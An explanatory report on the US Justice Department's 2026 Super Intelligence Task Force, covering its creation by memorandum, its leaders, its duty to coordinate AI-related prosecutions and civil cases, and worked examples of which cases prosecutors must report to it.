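# The US Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force on AI Misuse

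## What is the task force, and why is it named after "super intelligence"?

The Super Intelligence Task Force (DOJ-SITF) coordinates the US Department of Justice's criminal and civil cases over the misuse of artificial intelligence. Attorney General Todd Blanche set it up in an internal memorandum dated October 13, 2026, according to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by the trade publication Nextgov. The department announced the task force on November 5. Officials want to keep misuse of AI from compromising American leadership in the technology, according to J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), which relays the press release. The offenders they named are foreign states and the actors those states sponsor, transnational criminal organizations, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud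 or other unlawful conduct. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss lead the group.

The department was already pursuing offenders of these kinds. On the day of Blanche's memorandum, the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions* (2026) announced actions against North Korean schemes to fund the regime through remote IT jobs, which had reached more than 70 US companies. Investigators must have built those cases well before the new task force could have coordinated anything. Blanche added a single place in the department for coordinating work on AI misuse. Stanciuc noted that the department did not give the task force's staff numbers or cost.

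The Justice Department's task force has almost the same name as the Super Intelligence Force (the White House Force), a government-wide group under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. President Trump announced the White House Force on October 4 (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes the task force as the department's main link to the White House Force. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) mistakenly credited Clayton's group with new guidance on corporate compliance that came from the Department of Justice (2026), working with its own task force.

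### The name

The task force deals with all kinds of AI. Its name comes from an executive order that Trump signed on September 29, 2026, after a White House summit with technology executives. The order makes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the federal government's preferred term for AI. Several of the executives signed a separate accord with the administration that day (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). According to Giella, executive agencies must now use the new term in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other "non-statutory documents". The White House argued that the term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy".

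The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" but keeps the existing legal definition in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. Congress adopted that definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It covers any "machine-based system" that, given objectives set by people, can produce "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the rest of the definition, such systems use input from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into a model through automated analysis, and use the model to work out options for information or action.

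Nothing in this wording sets a minimum level of ability. A bank's credit-scoring software qualifies, and so does a spam filter.

The definition could still change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The 60 days ran out on November 28, but on December 6 Giella still defined the term using the existing statutory wording. Dickey, a lawyer who advises companies, wrote in *AI by any other name?* the day after the signing that the order creates "a terminology challenge for governance programs" while existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now.

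Researchers use the word differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* reserves it for an intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually every domain that matters to them. Technology companies vary the wording, but Giella explains that they usually mean something hypothetical that exceeds human abilities, and that they usually write it as one word without capitals. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon and doubted that humanity could keep control of systems "1000x smarter" than people in every field. Despite its name, the task force has a remit much closer to ordinary police work than to guarding against AI that escapes human control.

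Suppose a fraudster copies half a minute of a student's voice from a public video, feeds it to a commercial voice-cloning program, and calls the student's grandmother. In her grandson's voice, he says that he has crashed a car and needs $8,000 for bail, and she sends the money. The program can only imitate speech, and no researcher would call it superintelligent. But it is a machine-based system that predicts, fragment by fragment, what the voice would sound like, to meet an objective set by a person (make this voice speak these words). In the federal government's vocabulary, the fraudster has misused Super Intelligence, and he falls into the category of individuals "engaged in fraud" that the department listed on November 5.

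One could object that the definition doesn't quite fit, since Congress wrote "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" and did not mention generated content such as speech. The OECD, the intergovernmental body whose 2019 definition has the same core wording, added "content" to its version in 2023. This makes little difference for the scammer, because tricking someone out of $8,000 over the telephone is fraud whether or not a computer supplied the voice. The breadth of the definition matters more inside the department, where it affects how many cases count as task force work.

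The new name has gained little acceptance outside the executive branch. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" regardless of the federal term. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for frontier language models at or near real superintelligence. Federal agencies use the new name inconsistently. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, opens with "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Readers therefore have to treat the two terms as synonyms in federal documents, while statutes and state rules keep the older one.

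### The parts of the Justice Department

The Attorney General heads the department and sits in the President's cabinet. Blanche was still acting Attorney General in mid-July 2026, when Law360 published *Blanche Called Anti-Weaponization Fund 'Mistake,' Per Durbin*, but he had the full title by the time the department announced the task force. The Deputy Attorney General runs the department from day to day and oversees most of its criminal and national security work. Woodward's post, Associate Attorney General, ranks third and mainly supervises the civil side. Weiss has a similar title, Associate Deputy Attorney General, but is a senior aide in the Deputy's office. The two leaders therefore come from the offices that oversee the department's criminal and civil work, and the task force's mandate covers both.

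Most of the department's specialist lawyers work in its litigating divisions. The Criminal Division handles complex crime, including computer crime, and the National Security Division handles espionage, sanctions and other cases involving foreign governments. The Civil Division brings and defends lawsuits for the government. Other divisions cover antitrust, civil rights and the environment. Prosecutors in the new Fraud Division recently received their own policy memorandum on corporate investigations, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*.

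The FBI is also part of the department, but its job is to investigate. Its agents interview witnesses, trace money and seize computers, then take what they find to a prosecutor, because an agent cannot bring a case to trial.

That prosecutor usually works for one of the 93 US attorneys. Each is the chief federal prosecutor for one of the country's 94 federal districts, except that a single US attorney covers both Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands. The President nominates them and the Senate confirms them, though temporary appointees often fill vacancies. Their offices bring the great majority of federal criminal cases and also represent the government in civil cases in their districts. If the grandmother in the example lived in Cleveland, the FBI's office there would probably investigate, and the US attorney for the Northern District of Ohio would decide whether to prosecute. Lawyers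 from the Criminal Division might join if the caller belonged to a large ring, and the National Security Division would get involved if the ring worked for a foreign government.

So a single type of misuse can turn up in dozens of offices, under different supervisors who may not know of one another's cases. Spreading cases across offices this way is the practical argument for a coordinating group, but it also makes coordination difficult, since US attorneys are used to running their own districts.

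### Charges, civil suits and resolutions

A criminal charge is the government's formal accusation that a person or company has committed a crime. For a serious federal crime, prosecutors normally need an indictment from a grand jury, a panel of citizens that meets in private. The jurors hear the prosecutors' evidence and vote on whether there is probable cause to believe that the accused committed the crime. This is a much lower standard than at trial, where prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt and a conviction can lead to prison. Charges therefore show what prosecutors believe and have chosen to pursue, but they don't establish guilt.

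In a civil suit, the department's lawyers file a complaint and ask a court for money or for an order requiring the defendant to do something or stop doing it. They don't need a grand jury, and in most civil cases they only have to show that their claim is more likely true than not. A defendant who loses does not go to prison. The defendant can be a person, a company or a state. On December 3, 2026, the department announced its second suit against Illinois over a law that grants in-state tuition to immigrants without legal status. The department's AI Litigation Task Force, which the new group has absorbed, had the job of challenging state AI laws in court.

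Most cases end without a full trial, which lawyers call a resolution. In a plea agreement, the defendant admits guilt, often to fewer or lesser charges, and a judge then passes sentence. About nine in ten federal criminal defendants plead guilty. In a civil settlement, the defendant usually pays, often without admitting wrongdoing.

A company can also enter a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the department files a charge but holds off on pursuing it, then drops it if the company keeps certain promises for a set period, such as paying a penalty and repairing its internal controls. Under a non-prosecution agreement, the department files no charge, on similar conditions. A count of trials would leave out nearly all of this activity, which helps to explain why the October memorandum requires prosecutors to notify the task force of AI-related resolutions as well as charges.

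### What an Attorney General's memorandum can and cannot do

The task force was created by a memorandum, which is an instruction from the head of an agency to its employees. It did not require an act of Congress or a court's approval. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the January memorandum that set up the earlier unit, is addressed to "all Department of Justice employees" and directly binds only them.

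An Attorney General's memorandum carries considerable force within the department. Federal law gives the Attorney General nearly all of the department's functions and the power to delegate them. An Attorney General can therefore use a memorandum to set up a unit or merge it into another, assign lawyers, demand reports, and decide which kinds of case come first. The Attorney General can also shape prosecutors' choices in individual cases. A memorandum from around the beginning of October 2026 lists factors on which prosecutors "must place great weight" when considering charges in corporate fraud cases, including threats to national security and harm to government programs, according to Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*.

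A memorandum cannot create a crime. In *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812), the Supreme Court held that federal courts may punish only conduct that Congress has first made criminal. Blanche can tell prosecutors to look harder for AI-enabled fraud, but they must still charge it under a statute and prove every element of the offense to a jury. An Attorney General also cannot strike down a state law by memorandum, so the January document could only assign lawyers to ask a court to do so.

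Weiss said on November 5 that the department has a responsibility to "ensure companies exercise vigorous internal controls so that SI technology behaves as intended". A memorandum cannot literally ensure this, because the department's internal instructions do not bind private companies, and a company that has broken no law can ignore them without penalty.

The influence is indirect. Prosecutors have wide discretion over whether to charge a company and what terms to offer it. The department's December 3 guidance sets out how prosecutors will judge the compliance programs (internal rules and checks against lawbreaking) of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. A company that fears an investigation has good reason to study the guidance, since a poor program could later deprive it of a lenient agreement. Lawyers will treat the document almost as a rule, although no court could enforce it as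 one.

A future Attorney General could also quickly dissolve Blanche's task force with a new memorandum. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported that Attorney General Pam Bondi created the January unit. Nine months later, her successor used another memorandum to fold it into a new one.

### Timeline, 2026

- **January 9:** Bondi creates the AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws.
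- **September 29:** Trump orders federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and technology executives sign a separate accord.
- **October 4:** Trump announces the White House Force, with Clayton at its head.
- **October 13:** Blanche creates the Justice Department's task force in an internal memorandum.
- **October 15:** The White House Force adopts its charter at its first official meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.
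- **November 5:** The Justice Department announces its task force to the public.
- **December 3:** The department issues guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI.

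## Who runs the task force, and what does the October memorandum tell it to do?

Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss jointly lead the task force. Woodward holds the Department of Justice's third-ranking post, which requires Senate confirmation. Weiss, whom the department called a co-chair in its December 3 press release, is a staff lawyer. He formally ranks below the assistant attorneys general, who run the divisions whose cases he is supposed to coordinate.

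### Woodward and Weiss

Woodward was a criminal defense lawyer before he joined the administration in 2025. His clients included Walt Nauta, the aide indicted alongside Trump in the classified documents case. Blanche represented Trump in the same case. The Senate confirmed Woodward as Associate Attorney General in October 2025. He supervises the Civil, Civil Rights, Antitrust, and Environment and Natural Resources divisions, as well as offices that give grants to local police and victims' services.

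Calling this the civil side of the department is not quite accurate, since antitrust lawyers also prosecute price-fixers and environmental lawyers prosecute polluters. Some software cases already fell within Woodward's area of responsibility before the task force was conceived. In 2024, for example, the Antitrust Division sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords who were supposed to be competing with one another.

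As an associate deputy attorney general, Weiss handles a set of subjects for the Deputy but supervises no division. In practice, the job means reading what the divisions send up, preparing decisions and carrying instructions back down. Through the Deputy, Weiss can reach nearly everyone who would investigate or prosecute a crime involving AI. But a US attorney who dislikes a request from Weiss can ask whether the Deputy really wants it.

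Woodward may already have found that formal authority over a task force doesn't guarantee control of it. Leo Terrell, who runs the department's antisemitism task force, reports to him. A former intern said Terrell spoke of keeping Woodward "in the dark", according to The Harvard Crimson's *‘Abusing and Threatening and Harassing’* (2026). Other former interns and department lawyers described an isolated, dysfunctional operation. The remark about Woodward rests on one intern's memory. Woodward leads the AI task force himself, so he doesn't supervise it through someone like Terrell. He also has four divisions to run.

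### Why civil and criminal lawyers need to talk early

The same conduct can lead to both a criminal charge and a civil suit. Suppose a company sells clinics a billing program that uses AI to read patients' charts, and the program inflates the clinics' bills to Medicare. Prosecutors in Boston may want to charge the company's executives, while civil lawyers in Washington may want to recover the money, and both teams will need the same emails.

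If the prosecutors obtain the emails through a grand jury, they can't simply pass them to the department's civil lawyers. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Sells Engineering* (1983) that the civil lawyers must show a particular need for grand jury material and get a court order to use it. If the civil lawyers go first, they can use a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena the department issues without a judge, and can generally share the results with prosecutors. Someone therefore has to choose a route in the first weeks of a case, when neither team may know that the other exists.

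A joint lead could help most with parallel cases of this kind. The department instructed its lawyers in 2012 to consult one another early about such cases, but for AI, two named officials are now responsible for making that happen. It's unclear from press reports on the memorandum who decides when the two disagree, though presumably Blanche does.

### The duties

Geekweek Interia's *USA szykują się na najgorsze. Specjalna jednostka ds. superinteligencji*, an article on a Polish technology site, describes the task force's duties. The task force is to coordinate prosecutors and investigators across the country in criminal and civil matters, and resolve problems where the responsibilities of departments and prosecutors' offices overlap. It is to give special attention to threats to critical infrastructure, national security and the interests of citizens. It must also prepare guidance on prosecuting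 crimes that involve AI, and assess whether companies have adequate safeguards against misuse.

Besides catching offenders, the task force takes over the staff, records and current work of the January unit, serves as the department's main link to the White House Force, and advises on future regulation. According to Geekweek Interia, that advice should support American technology and avoid excessive burdens on American companies.

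The task force's advisory duty can conflict with its assessment of companies. Suppose it finds that fraudsters keep getting past one developer's weak identity checks. A prosecutor would see a reason to recommend stricter rules for every developer, but the task force's instructions lean towards fewer rules. One can enforce existing law hard and still oppose new law, which is roughly the administration's position, but the people doing both jobs will sometimes have to choose which job to use their evidence for.

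The reports also differ over whether the task force will handle cases itself. Geekweek Interia describes it as "conducting and supervising" criminal proceedings, while Dille describes a group that coordinates the department's enforcement. Coordination is the more plausible reading. The task force would have no overlaps between offices to settle unless those offices still had their own cases, and two senior officials with other full-time duties could hardly run prosecutions. The lawyers from the January unit are a partial exception, because they were already handling litigation.

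The reports identify where those lawyers came from, but not where any other staff did. Their job was to challenge state laws in court, which requires skill in constitutional litigation. Tracing a ransom payment or prosecuting a fraud ring requires other skills, so the task force will have to borrow people who have them.

The reports don't specify which components must send members, how often the task force meets, or whether it must produce its own report by a set date. J News Network's account of the November press release gives the leaders, the targets and the officials' statements but no membership, schedule or budget, and Stanciuc found no figures for staff or cost. Congress gives the department's money to its established offices, so a task force without its own funds normally has to borrow lawyers whom other offices keep paying, and an office short of lawyers has good reason to lend few.

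The December guidance, the first public product, appeared 51 days after Blanche signed the memorandum. It concerns compliance programs, so it addresses the duty to assess companies' safeguards. Guidance on prosecuting people who misuse AI is a separate task, and the December document offers little help to a prosecutor deciding whether to charge, for example, a voice-cloning scammer.

### The three groups of targets

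The department's three groups of targets are foreign state actors, transnational criminal organizations, and individuals and companies. It described the first two by who they are and the third by what they do.

A foreign state actor might be an intelligence officer, and a state-sponsored one might be a hacker whom that officer pays. These cases usually go to the National Security Division. Many of the defendants live in countries that won't extradite them, so an indictment may serve mainly to expose a scheme, support sanctions or make travel risky for them. The line between state and private crime can be hard to draw. In the remote-work schemes that funded North Korea, for example, ordinary payroll fraud against a company in Ohio can help fund a weapons program.

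Transnational criminal organizations work across borders for profit. In Southeast Asian scam compounds, for example, hundreds of workers message strangers abroad and draw them into fake investments. AI makes this work cheaper because a language model can write fluent English for a worker who speaks none. The department had already launched the Scam Center Strike Force in November 2025 to address this problem. A case against a compound that uses chatbots could belong to both the strike force and the task force.

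The words about individuals and companies are much broader. The department wrote "fraud or other unlawful conduct", and unlawful conduct includes civil violations as well as crimes. Read literally, the phrase covers anyone in the other two groups and anyone else who breaks a federal law with the help of AI. It would cover a landlord whose screening software illegally discriminates and a student who uses a chatbot to write a threatening letter to a judge. So the list serves as a statement of priorities, but a prosecutor couldn't use it to determine which cases fall outside the task force's remit.

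It is also unclear whether the task force is concerned with crimes committed using AI or crimes that target it. According to J News Network's account of the press release, the task force is meant both to protect critical technologies and to prosecute people who use them unlawfully. An engineer who copies a company's secret model designs for a foreign competitor may never misuse an AI system, but the case would still fit the aim of protecting the technology, and probably the aim of preserving American leadership.

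### What "coordinate" means when other offices keep their cases

Federal law makes each US attorney responsible for prosecuting federal offenses in their district, under the Attorney General's supervision. Blanche could move an AI case from one office to another or put his own lawyers in charge of it. But if task force leaders did this routinely, they would soon antagonize their colleagues and have more cases than they could manage.

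The department has long used weaker and stronger ways of controlling cases from Washington. The weakest is notice, where a local prosecutor tells headquarters what is happening and carries on. Consultation is stronger. For example, prosecutors must talk to the Criminal Division's computer crime specialists before bringing a charge under the main federal computer crime statute. The strongest is approval, which a US attorney needs from the Criminal Division to bring a racketeering indictment.

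The October memorandum requires notice of AI-related charges and resolutions, but none of the reports describes a power to approve or block a case. The task force's formal authority is therefore relatively weak, although prosecutors will give a call from the office of the Associate Attorney General more weight than the rules require.

Suppose the caller who cloned a grandson's voice belongs to a ring with victims in Cleveland, Tampa and Phoenix. Three FBI field offices open files, and three US attorneys take an interest. If the task force learns of all three cases, it can put the prosecutors in touch, suggest that Tampa lead because the money went through a bank there, and ask the National Security Division whether it recognizes the bank accounts. It can also warn Phoenix against arresting a minor member of the ring a week before Cleveland's agents plan to search the leader's house. If Phoenix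 refuses to wait, Weiss can take the dispute to the Deputy, who has authority over both offices.

Fraud is the area with the most coordinating bodies. In April 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced the creation of the National Fraud Enforcement Division, the "Fraud Division" in MLex's report, to protect government money and the tax system. The division supports Vice President J.D. Vance's separate Task Force to Eliminate Fraud, which covers the whole government and concentrates on federal benefit programs.

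A gang that uses AI to file 4,000 false benefit claims would therefore interest the Fraud Division, Vance's group, the AI task force and the local US attorney, as well as the agency that paid the claims. The AI task force has the weakest case for leading, because the crime is filing false claims and AI only increased their number. It could still be useful if its members recognize the same software in another case. Whether that justifies involving another group depends on how often it happens, and a month of work is too short to tell.

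### What the three officials said they wanted

Blanche's November 5 statement matches the memorandum best. According to J News Network, he promised to keep identifying and prosecuting people who use AI illegally, especially those who target taxpayers, critical infrastructure or national security. He also spoke of a partnership with Clayton. The memorandum provides for enforcement in those areas and the link to the White House Force.

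Woodward said that the group would promote innovation and prevent misuse. Preventing misuse is harder than punishing it, though the threat of prosecution may deter some offenders. The group will have to support innovation mostly through its advice on regulation and restraint in choosing cases. In December, Woodward added the aim of giving businesses "predictability" in how the department will assess their compliance, and businesses can check whether it does so. According to the Department of Justice, he also spoke of Americans whom companies might victimize "inadvertently", which is a different concern from foreign spies and organized crime.

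Weiss described the broadest role for the department, saying on November 5 that it had a responsibility to ensure strong internal controls at companies, deter improper use and "harden regular reporting on SI risk and response". The duty to assess companies' safeguards partly supports his claim about controls, but assessing a safeguard after something has gone wrong is a much smaller power than ensuring that every company has one.

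The duties described in press accounts do less to support the reporting aim. Weiss didn't explain who would report to whom. If he meant that prosecutors would report to the task force, the notification rule partly covers this, although charges and resolutions are a poor record of risk. If he meant that companies would report their risks to the government, none of those duties requires them to.

Weiss's language in November may come from the September accord between the White House and technology companies. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, found that the December guidance cites this accord. Under the accord, companies should have rigorous internal controls to make sure that their technology operates as planned, and should find and fix problems quickly. Weiss's remarks closely resemble these terms. If the accord is the source, he was describing promises that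 some companies had made voluntarily and treating them as a general goal for law enforcement.

By December the department was describing a more modest role. Smalley reported that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI development or deployment, though it still intended to investigate and prosecute misconduct. Weiss still told companies that they must act responsibly, but he no longer spoke of ensuring that they did. He now urged them to limit what AI agents are allowed to do, monitor the agents' effects in real time and "welcome independent testing".

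Weiss also inherited the department's approach to companies' handling of AI, though he described it more ambitiously. An earlier Department of Justice paper on AI lists a requirement that prosecutors consider how well a company manages AI risks when they assess its compliance efforts in a criminal or antitrust investigation.

### The 23 days before the announcement

The officials did not explain in their November 5 statements why they waited after Blanche signed the memorandum. An internal order takes effect when the Attorney General signs it, so the group could have started work in October without telling the public.

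The White House Force adopted its charter two days after Blanche made his own group the main link to the Force, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Waiting for the charter could explain a delay of a few days, but not three weeks.

The announcement came two days after the November 3 midterm elections. The timing may mean nothing, since the department's tradition of avoiding investigative steps that might affect a coming vote doesn't cover setting up an internal group, and officials often announce new initiatives during campaigns. On Friday of the same week, a top legal adviser to Blanche announced their departure, after several other prominent resignations since the Republican defeat, according to Law360's *Top Blanche Adviser Among Latest To Exit DOJ*.

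### Two earlier task forces

In February 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions ordered the creation of a Cyber-Digital Task Force. According to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Sessions Announces New Cybersecurity Task Force*, it was to survey the department's many efforts against cyber threats and work out how federal law enforcement could do better. Sessions asked for a report by the end of June. Sujit Raman, who chaired the task force, was an associate deputy attorney general like Weiss.

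Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein released the task force's first report in July 2018. The long public document included a policy on when the department should tell the public about foreign influence operations. In October 2020 the task force published a second report, on how prosecutors should deal with crime involving cryptocurrency. The reports explained the department's thinking and gave prosecutors guidance, but nobody could easily show how many cases went better because of them.

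The Disruptive Technology Strike Force of 2023 had a narrower subject and more people in the field. The Justice and Commerce departments launched it to stop hostile states from illegally acquiring advanced American technology and set up teams in more than ten cities, according to the Department of Commerce's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. Commerce runs the export controls that many of these cases involve, and its agents worked with the FBI, Homeland Security investigators and local federal prosecutors.

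The Strike Force announced its first five cases three months after its launch and had brought 14 by the end of its first year. In one of the first, prosecutors accused a former Apple engineer of stealing source code for self-driving technology. He had flown to China years before the charges became public, so the case led to an indictment but no trial.

AI soon became part of the Strike Force's work. In February 2024 Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that AI would be one of its top priorities, according to *DOJ Announces Stiffer Penalties for Crimes Committed with the Use of AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The next month the FBI arrested Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. A jury convicted him in January 2026. If the case had arisen this autumn, both the Strike Force and the new task force could plausibly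 have claimed it.

Like the Cyber-Digital Task Force, Blanche's group writes guidance and gives advice, and it shares the Strike Force's interest in bringing cases against foreign adversaries. But Sessions gave the Cyber-Digital Task Force a deadline, and the Strike Force had investigators and prosecutors in particular cities who were expected to find cases together. The press accounts of Blanche's memorandum describe neither a deadline nor local teams, so his task force depends more on what other offices choose to send it.

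## What must prosecutors tell the task force about AI-related cases?

The October memorandum requires prosecutors to notify the task force of AI-related charges and resolutions, such as pleas and settlements. Without this rule, the task force would learn of most cases only by chance or from news reports.

The rule has received little press coverage. Geekweek Interia's list of the task force's duties omits it, as does J News Network's account of the November press release. It is therefore unclear how many days' notice an office must give, whether it can notify the task force after filing a charge, and whether a short email is enough.

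The duty presumably falls on the office that brings the charge or negotiates the resolution, usually a US attorney's office but sometimes a litigating division in Washington. On a plain reading, the rule does not cover an investigation the FBI has just opened, and applies only once prosecutors are ready to charge or settle. If they quietly drop the matter, the task force may never hear of it. A formal non-prosecution agreement with a company would be covered, because lawyers count it as a resolution.

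Civil settlements almost certainly count too, since the task force coordinates civil as well as criminal enforcement. It is less clear whether new civil suits count. The government doesn't "charge" anyone in a civil suit, so a lawyer who read the requirement literally could file one and not report it until it settled. That would be an odd result given the task force's coordinating role, and a prudent office would report the suit when it files.

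### Notification, consultation and approval

The Justice Manual, the department's rulebook for its own lawyers, requires them to notify, consult or get approval from officials in Washington, depending on the case.

The manual's "urgent reports" are a form of notification. A US attorney's office sends one to the department's leaders when it expects a major development in a significant case, such as the indictment of a big-city mayor, so that they can prepare for questions from reporters or Congress. The office doesn't have to wait for an answer.

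Requiring consultation, as the department does in federal hacking cases, gives Washington more influence. Under a 2022 department policy, prosecutors can disagree with the computer crime specialists' advice. But if the specialists recommend against a charge, prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General before bringing it, and in some cases they need the Deputy's approval.

A prosecutor seeking approval for a racketeering indictment sends the Criminal Division a draft and a long memorandum on the evidence and the law. Lawyers there often ask for changes, and the review normally takes weeks.

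The new rule requires only notice, so a US attorney who has sent the notice has complied, and the task force can't use the rule to delay or stop the case. Before October, Woodward and Weiss could already ask an office to wait if they knew about the case, and the rule makes it much more likely that they will know.

Defendants cannot enforce the rule, because the manual states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, and judges rarely punish the government for breaking its internal procedures. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use recordings that tax agents had made without the approval their agency's regulations required. Officials in Washington might criticize a prosecutor who forgets to notify the task force, but the indictment would almost certainly stand.

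### A voice-cloning fraudster

In the example of the caller who imitated a student's voice and got $8,000 from the student's grandmother in Cleveland, FBI agents trace the payment to a man in Akron and search his apartment. They find a voice-cloning program on his laptop, along with the clip of the student that he fed into it. The US attorney for the Northern District of Ohio decides to seek an indictment for wire fraud, which covers schemes to cheat people by telephone or over the internet.

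This charge is clearly AI-related, because the program produced the lie that the grandmother believed. The US attorney's office notifies the task force and takes the case to the grand jury. If the notice names the program and the bank accounts, someone in Washington can check whether either has appeared in cases in Tampa or Phoenix. When the man pleads guilty eight months later, the office sends a second notice, because a plea is a resolution. Whoever keeps the records has to match the second notice to the first, or the task force will count the same man twice.

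The office should be careful about what it puts in the notice, because the task force also works with civil lawyers and the *Sells* decision limits what prosecutors can share with them from a grand jury. A description of the scheme based on the agents' own search should be safe, but a summary of what a witness told the grand jury could breach that limit if the notice reached a civil lawyer.

Without the laptop, the classification would be much less certain. Swindlers were making tearful calls to grandparents and pretending to be a grandchild in jail long before anyone could clone a voice, and many of those victims were also sure they had recognized the caller. The grandmother probably has no recording, and the prosecutor can prove wire fraud without showing how the man produced the voice. Most prosecutors wouldn't have an agent spend a week finding out, so the notification rule may depend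 on a fact that nobody has any other reason to establish.

### A hospital with bad billing software

A hospital buys a program that uses a language model to read patients' charts and choose the billing codes. The program regularly picks codes that make patients look sicker than they were, and Medicare overpays by $60 million. After a long civil investigation, the hospital, which is short of cash, offers to settle for $45 million, and nobody faces a criminal charge.

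The settlement is a resolution and the software caused the overpayment, so the civil lawyers should notify the task force. They should probably do so even if the hospital bought the program in good faith and was only careless in checking it, because the rule covers "AI-related" resolutions, a wider category than deliberate misuse.

Woodward could block the deal in this case, but his power to do so comes from the department's regulations, not the October memorandum. Under those regulations, the head of a division can accept a settlement only if the amount given up is no more than $10 million or 15 percent of the government's claim, whichever is greater. Here 15 percent is $9 million, so the limit is $10 million, and the department would be giving up $15 million. The decision therefore goes to the Deputy or the Associate Attorney General, and Woodward, as Associate, supervises the Civil Division.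 He would receive the notice as a leader of the task force and the settlement for approval as Associate Attorney General. If he rejected the settlement, the hospital's lawyers might reasonably believe that the task force had blocked it.

The timing of the notice is less satisfactory. Many Medicare cases begin when an employee files a whistleblower suit under seal, which keeps it secret while the department investigates. The seal lasts 60 days at first, but judges often extend it, sometimes for years. If prosecutors first notify the task force at settlement, the vendor may by then have sold the same program to 40 other hospitals.

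The kind of software the hospital used also matters. Older billing programs follow fixed rules written by people, such as adding a certain code whenever a chart mentions both pneumonia and a ventilator. Most engineers wouldn't call that AI today. A lawyer could still argue that it fits the broad statutory definition, since the program analyzes information automatically and makes recommendations for an objective that people set. On that reading, a large share of health care fraud settlements would be AI-related, because hardly any hospitals still prepare bills by hand.

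### A bank robber who asked for directions

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for the quickest way from his apartment to a bank on Euclid Avenue. He robs the bank of $3,100 by passing the teller a note and is caught two blocks away. Agents find the conversation on his phone. Does the US attorney have to report the case to the task force?

A bank robbery doesn't seem AI-related just because the robber used AI to find the bank. A paper map would have worked as well, and the teller would have been just as frightened. But a test the department has already proposed would cover him. In 2024 it asked the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, for tougher sentences for defendants who used AI while preparing a crime, committing it or trying to avoid arrest, according to Law360's *DOJ Gets Crash Course In AI As Attys Brace For Crackdown*. Prosecutors would not have had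 to show that using the AI took any special skill. Anna Gressel, a lawyer at the firm Paul Weiss, told Law360 that the proposal reflected the department's concern about AI making complex crimes easier to commit. Finding a bank is not complex, so the proposal would have covered the robber even though his use of AI doesn't raise that concern.

Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, used a narrower test that same year. She said prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences where someone deliberately misused AI to make a white-collar crime "significantly more serious", SecurityWeek reported. The robber's case doesn't meet that test because bank robbery isn't a white-collar crime and the directions didn't make it any worse.

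Both tests concerned punishment, where a loose definition can add years to a defendant's time in prison. Reporting an extra case takes a prosecutor only a few minutes, so the department can define reportable cases more broadly, but it still needs a limit. Phone maps also use machine learning to predict traffic, and if the rule covered every robber who had looked up a route, the task force would learn little about AI misuse from the reports.

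A sensible test would be whether the crime would have gone differently without the AI. The cloned voice clearly meets that test, and so does the hospital's software if it chose the false codes itself. The directions don't, but if the robber had asked which branches had no guard, or how long the police usually take to arrive, the answers might have changed which bank he robbed and how, and the office should probably send a notice. Many cases would still be borderline, such as a swindler who writes his own emails and has a chatbot fix the grammar. The department will need worked examples for those, or the 93 US attorneys will draw the line in different places.

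### What the department could gain

The best argument for the rule is that the government should not contradict itself in court. Suppose civil lawyers in Boston accuse a hospital of ignoring errors in its billing software that any competent manager would have noticed, while prosecutors in Houston charge the software's vendor with hiding the same errors and describe its hospital customers as victims who could not have known. Both accounts might be true of the hospitals involved, but each defendant's lawyers will quote the government's filing in the other case. Someone who saw both drafts could at least make the wording consistent.

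Woodward came close to making this argument in the Department of Justice's December press release, where he promised predictability. Companies would benefit just as much from being able to predict what prosecutors will argue about AI in court, but he did not say this or mention the notification rule.

The notices would also let the department count AI cases. An indictment for wire fraud cites the same statute whether the defendant cloned a voice or simply lied, so a search by statute can't separate the two. With a count, the department could judge whether it has enough technical specialists and where to put them. The count would cover only prosecutions, which can rise because offices are paying more attention, even if criminals are doing nothing new.

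A rule about reporting charges and resolutions doesn't give the task force early warning of new patterns. By the time prosecutors are ready to charge someone, they have often been investigating for a year or more, and the people who wrote the scam software may have moved on to another version. To spot patterns early, the task force needs to hear from FBI agents when they open a case.

### What could go wrong

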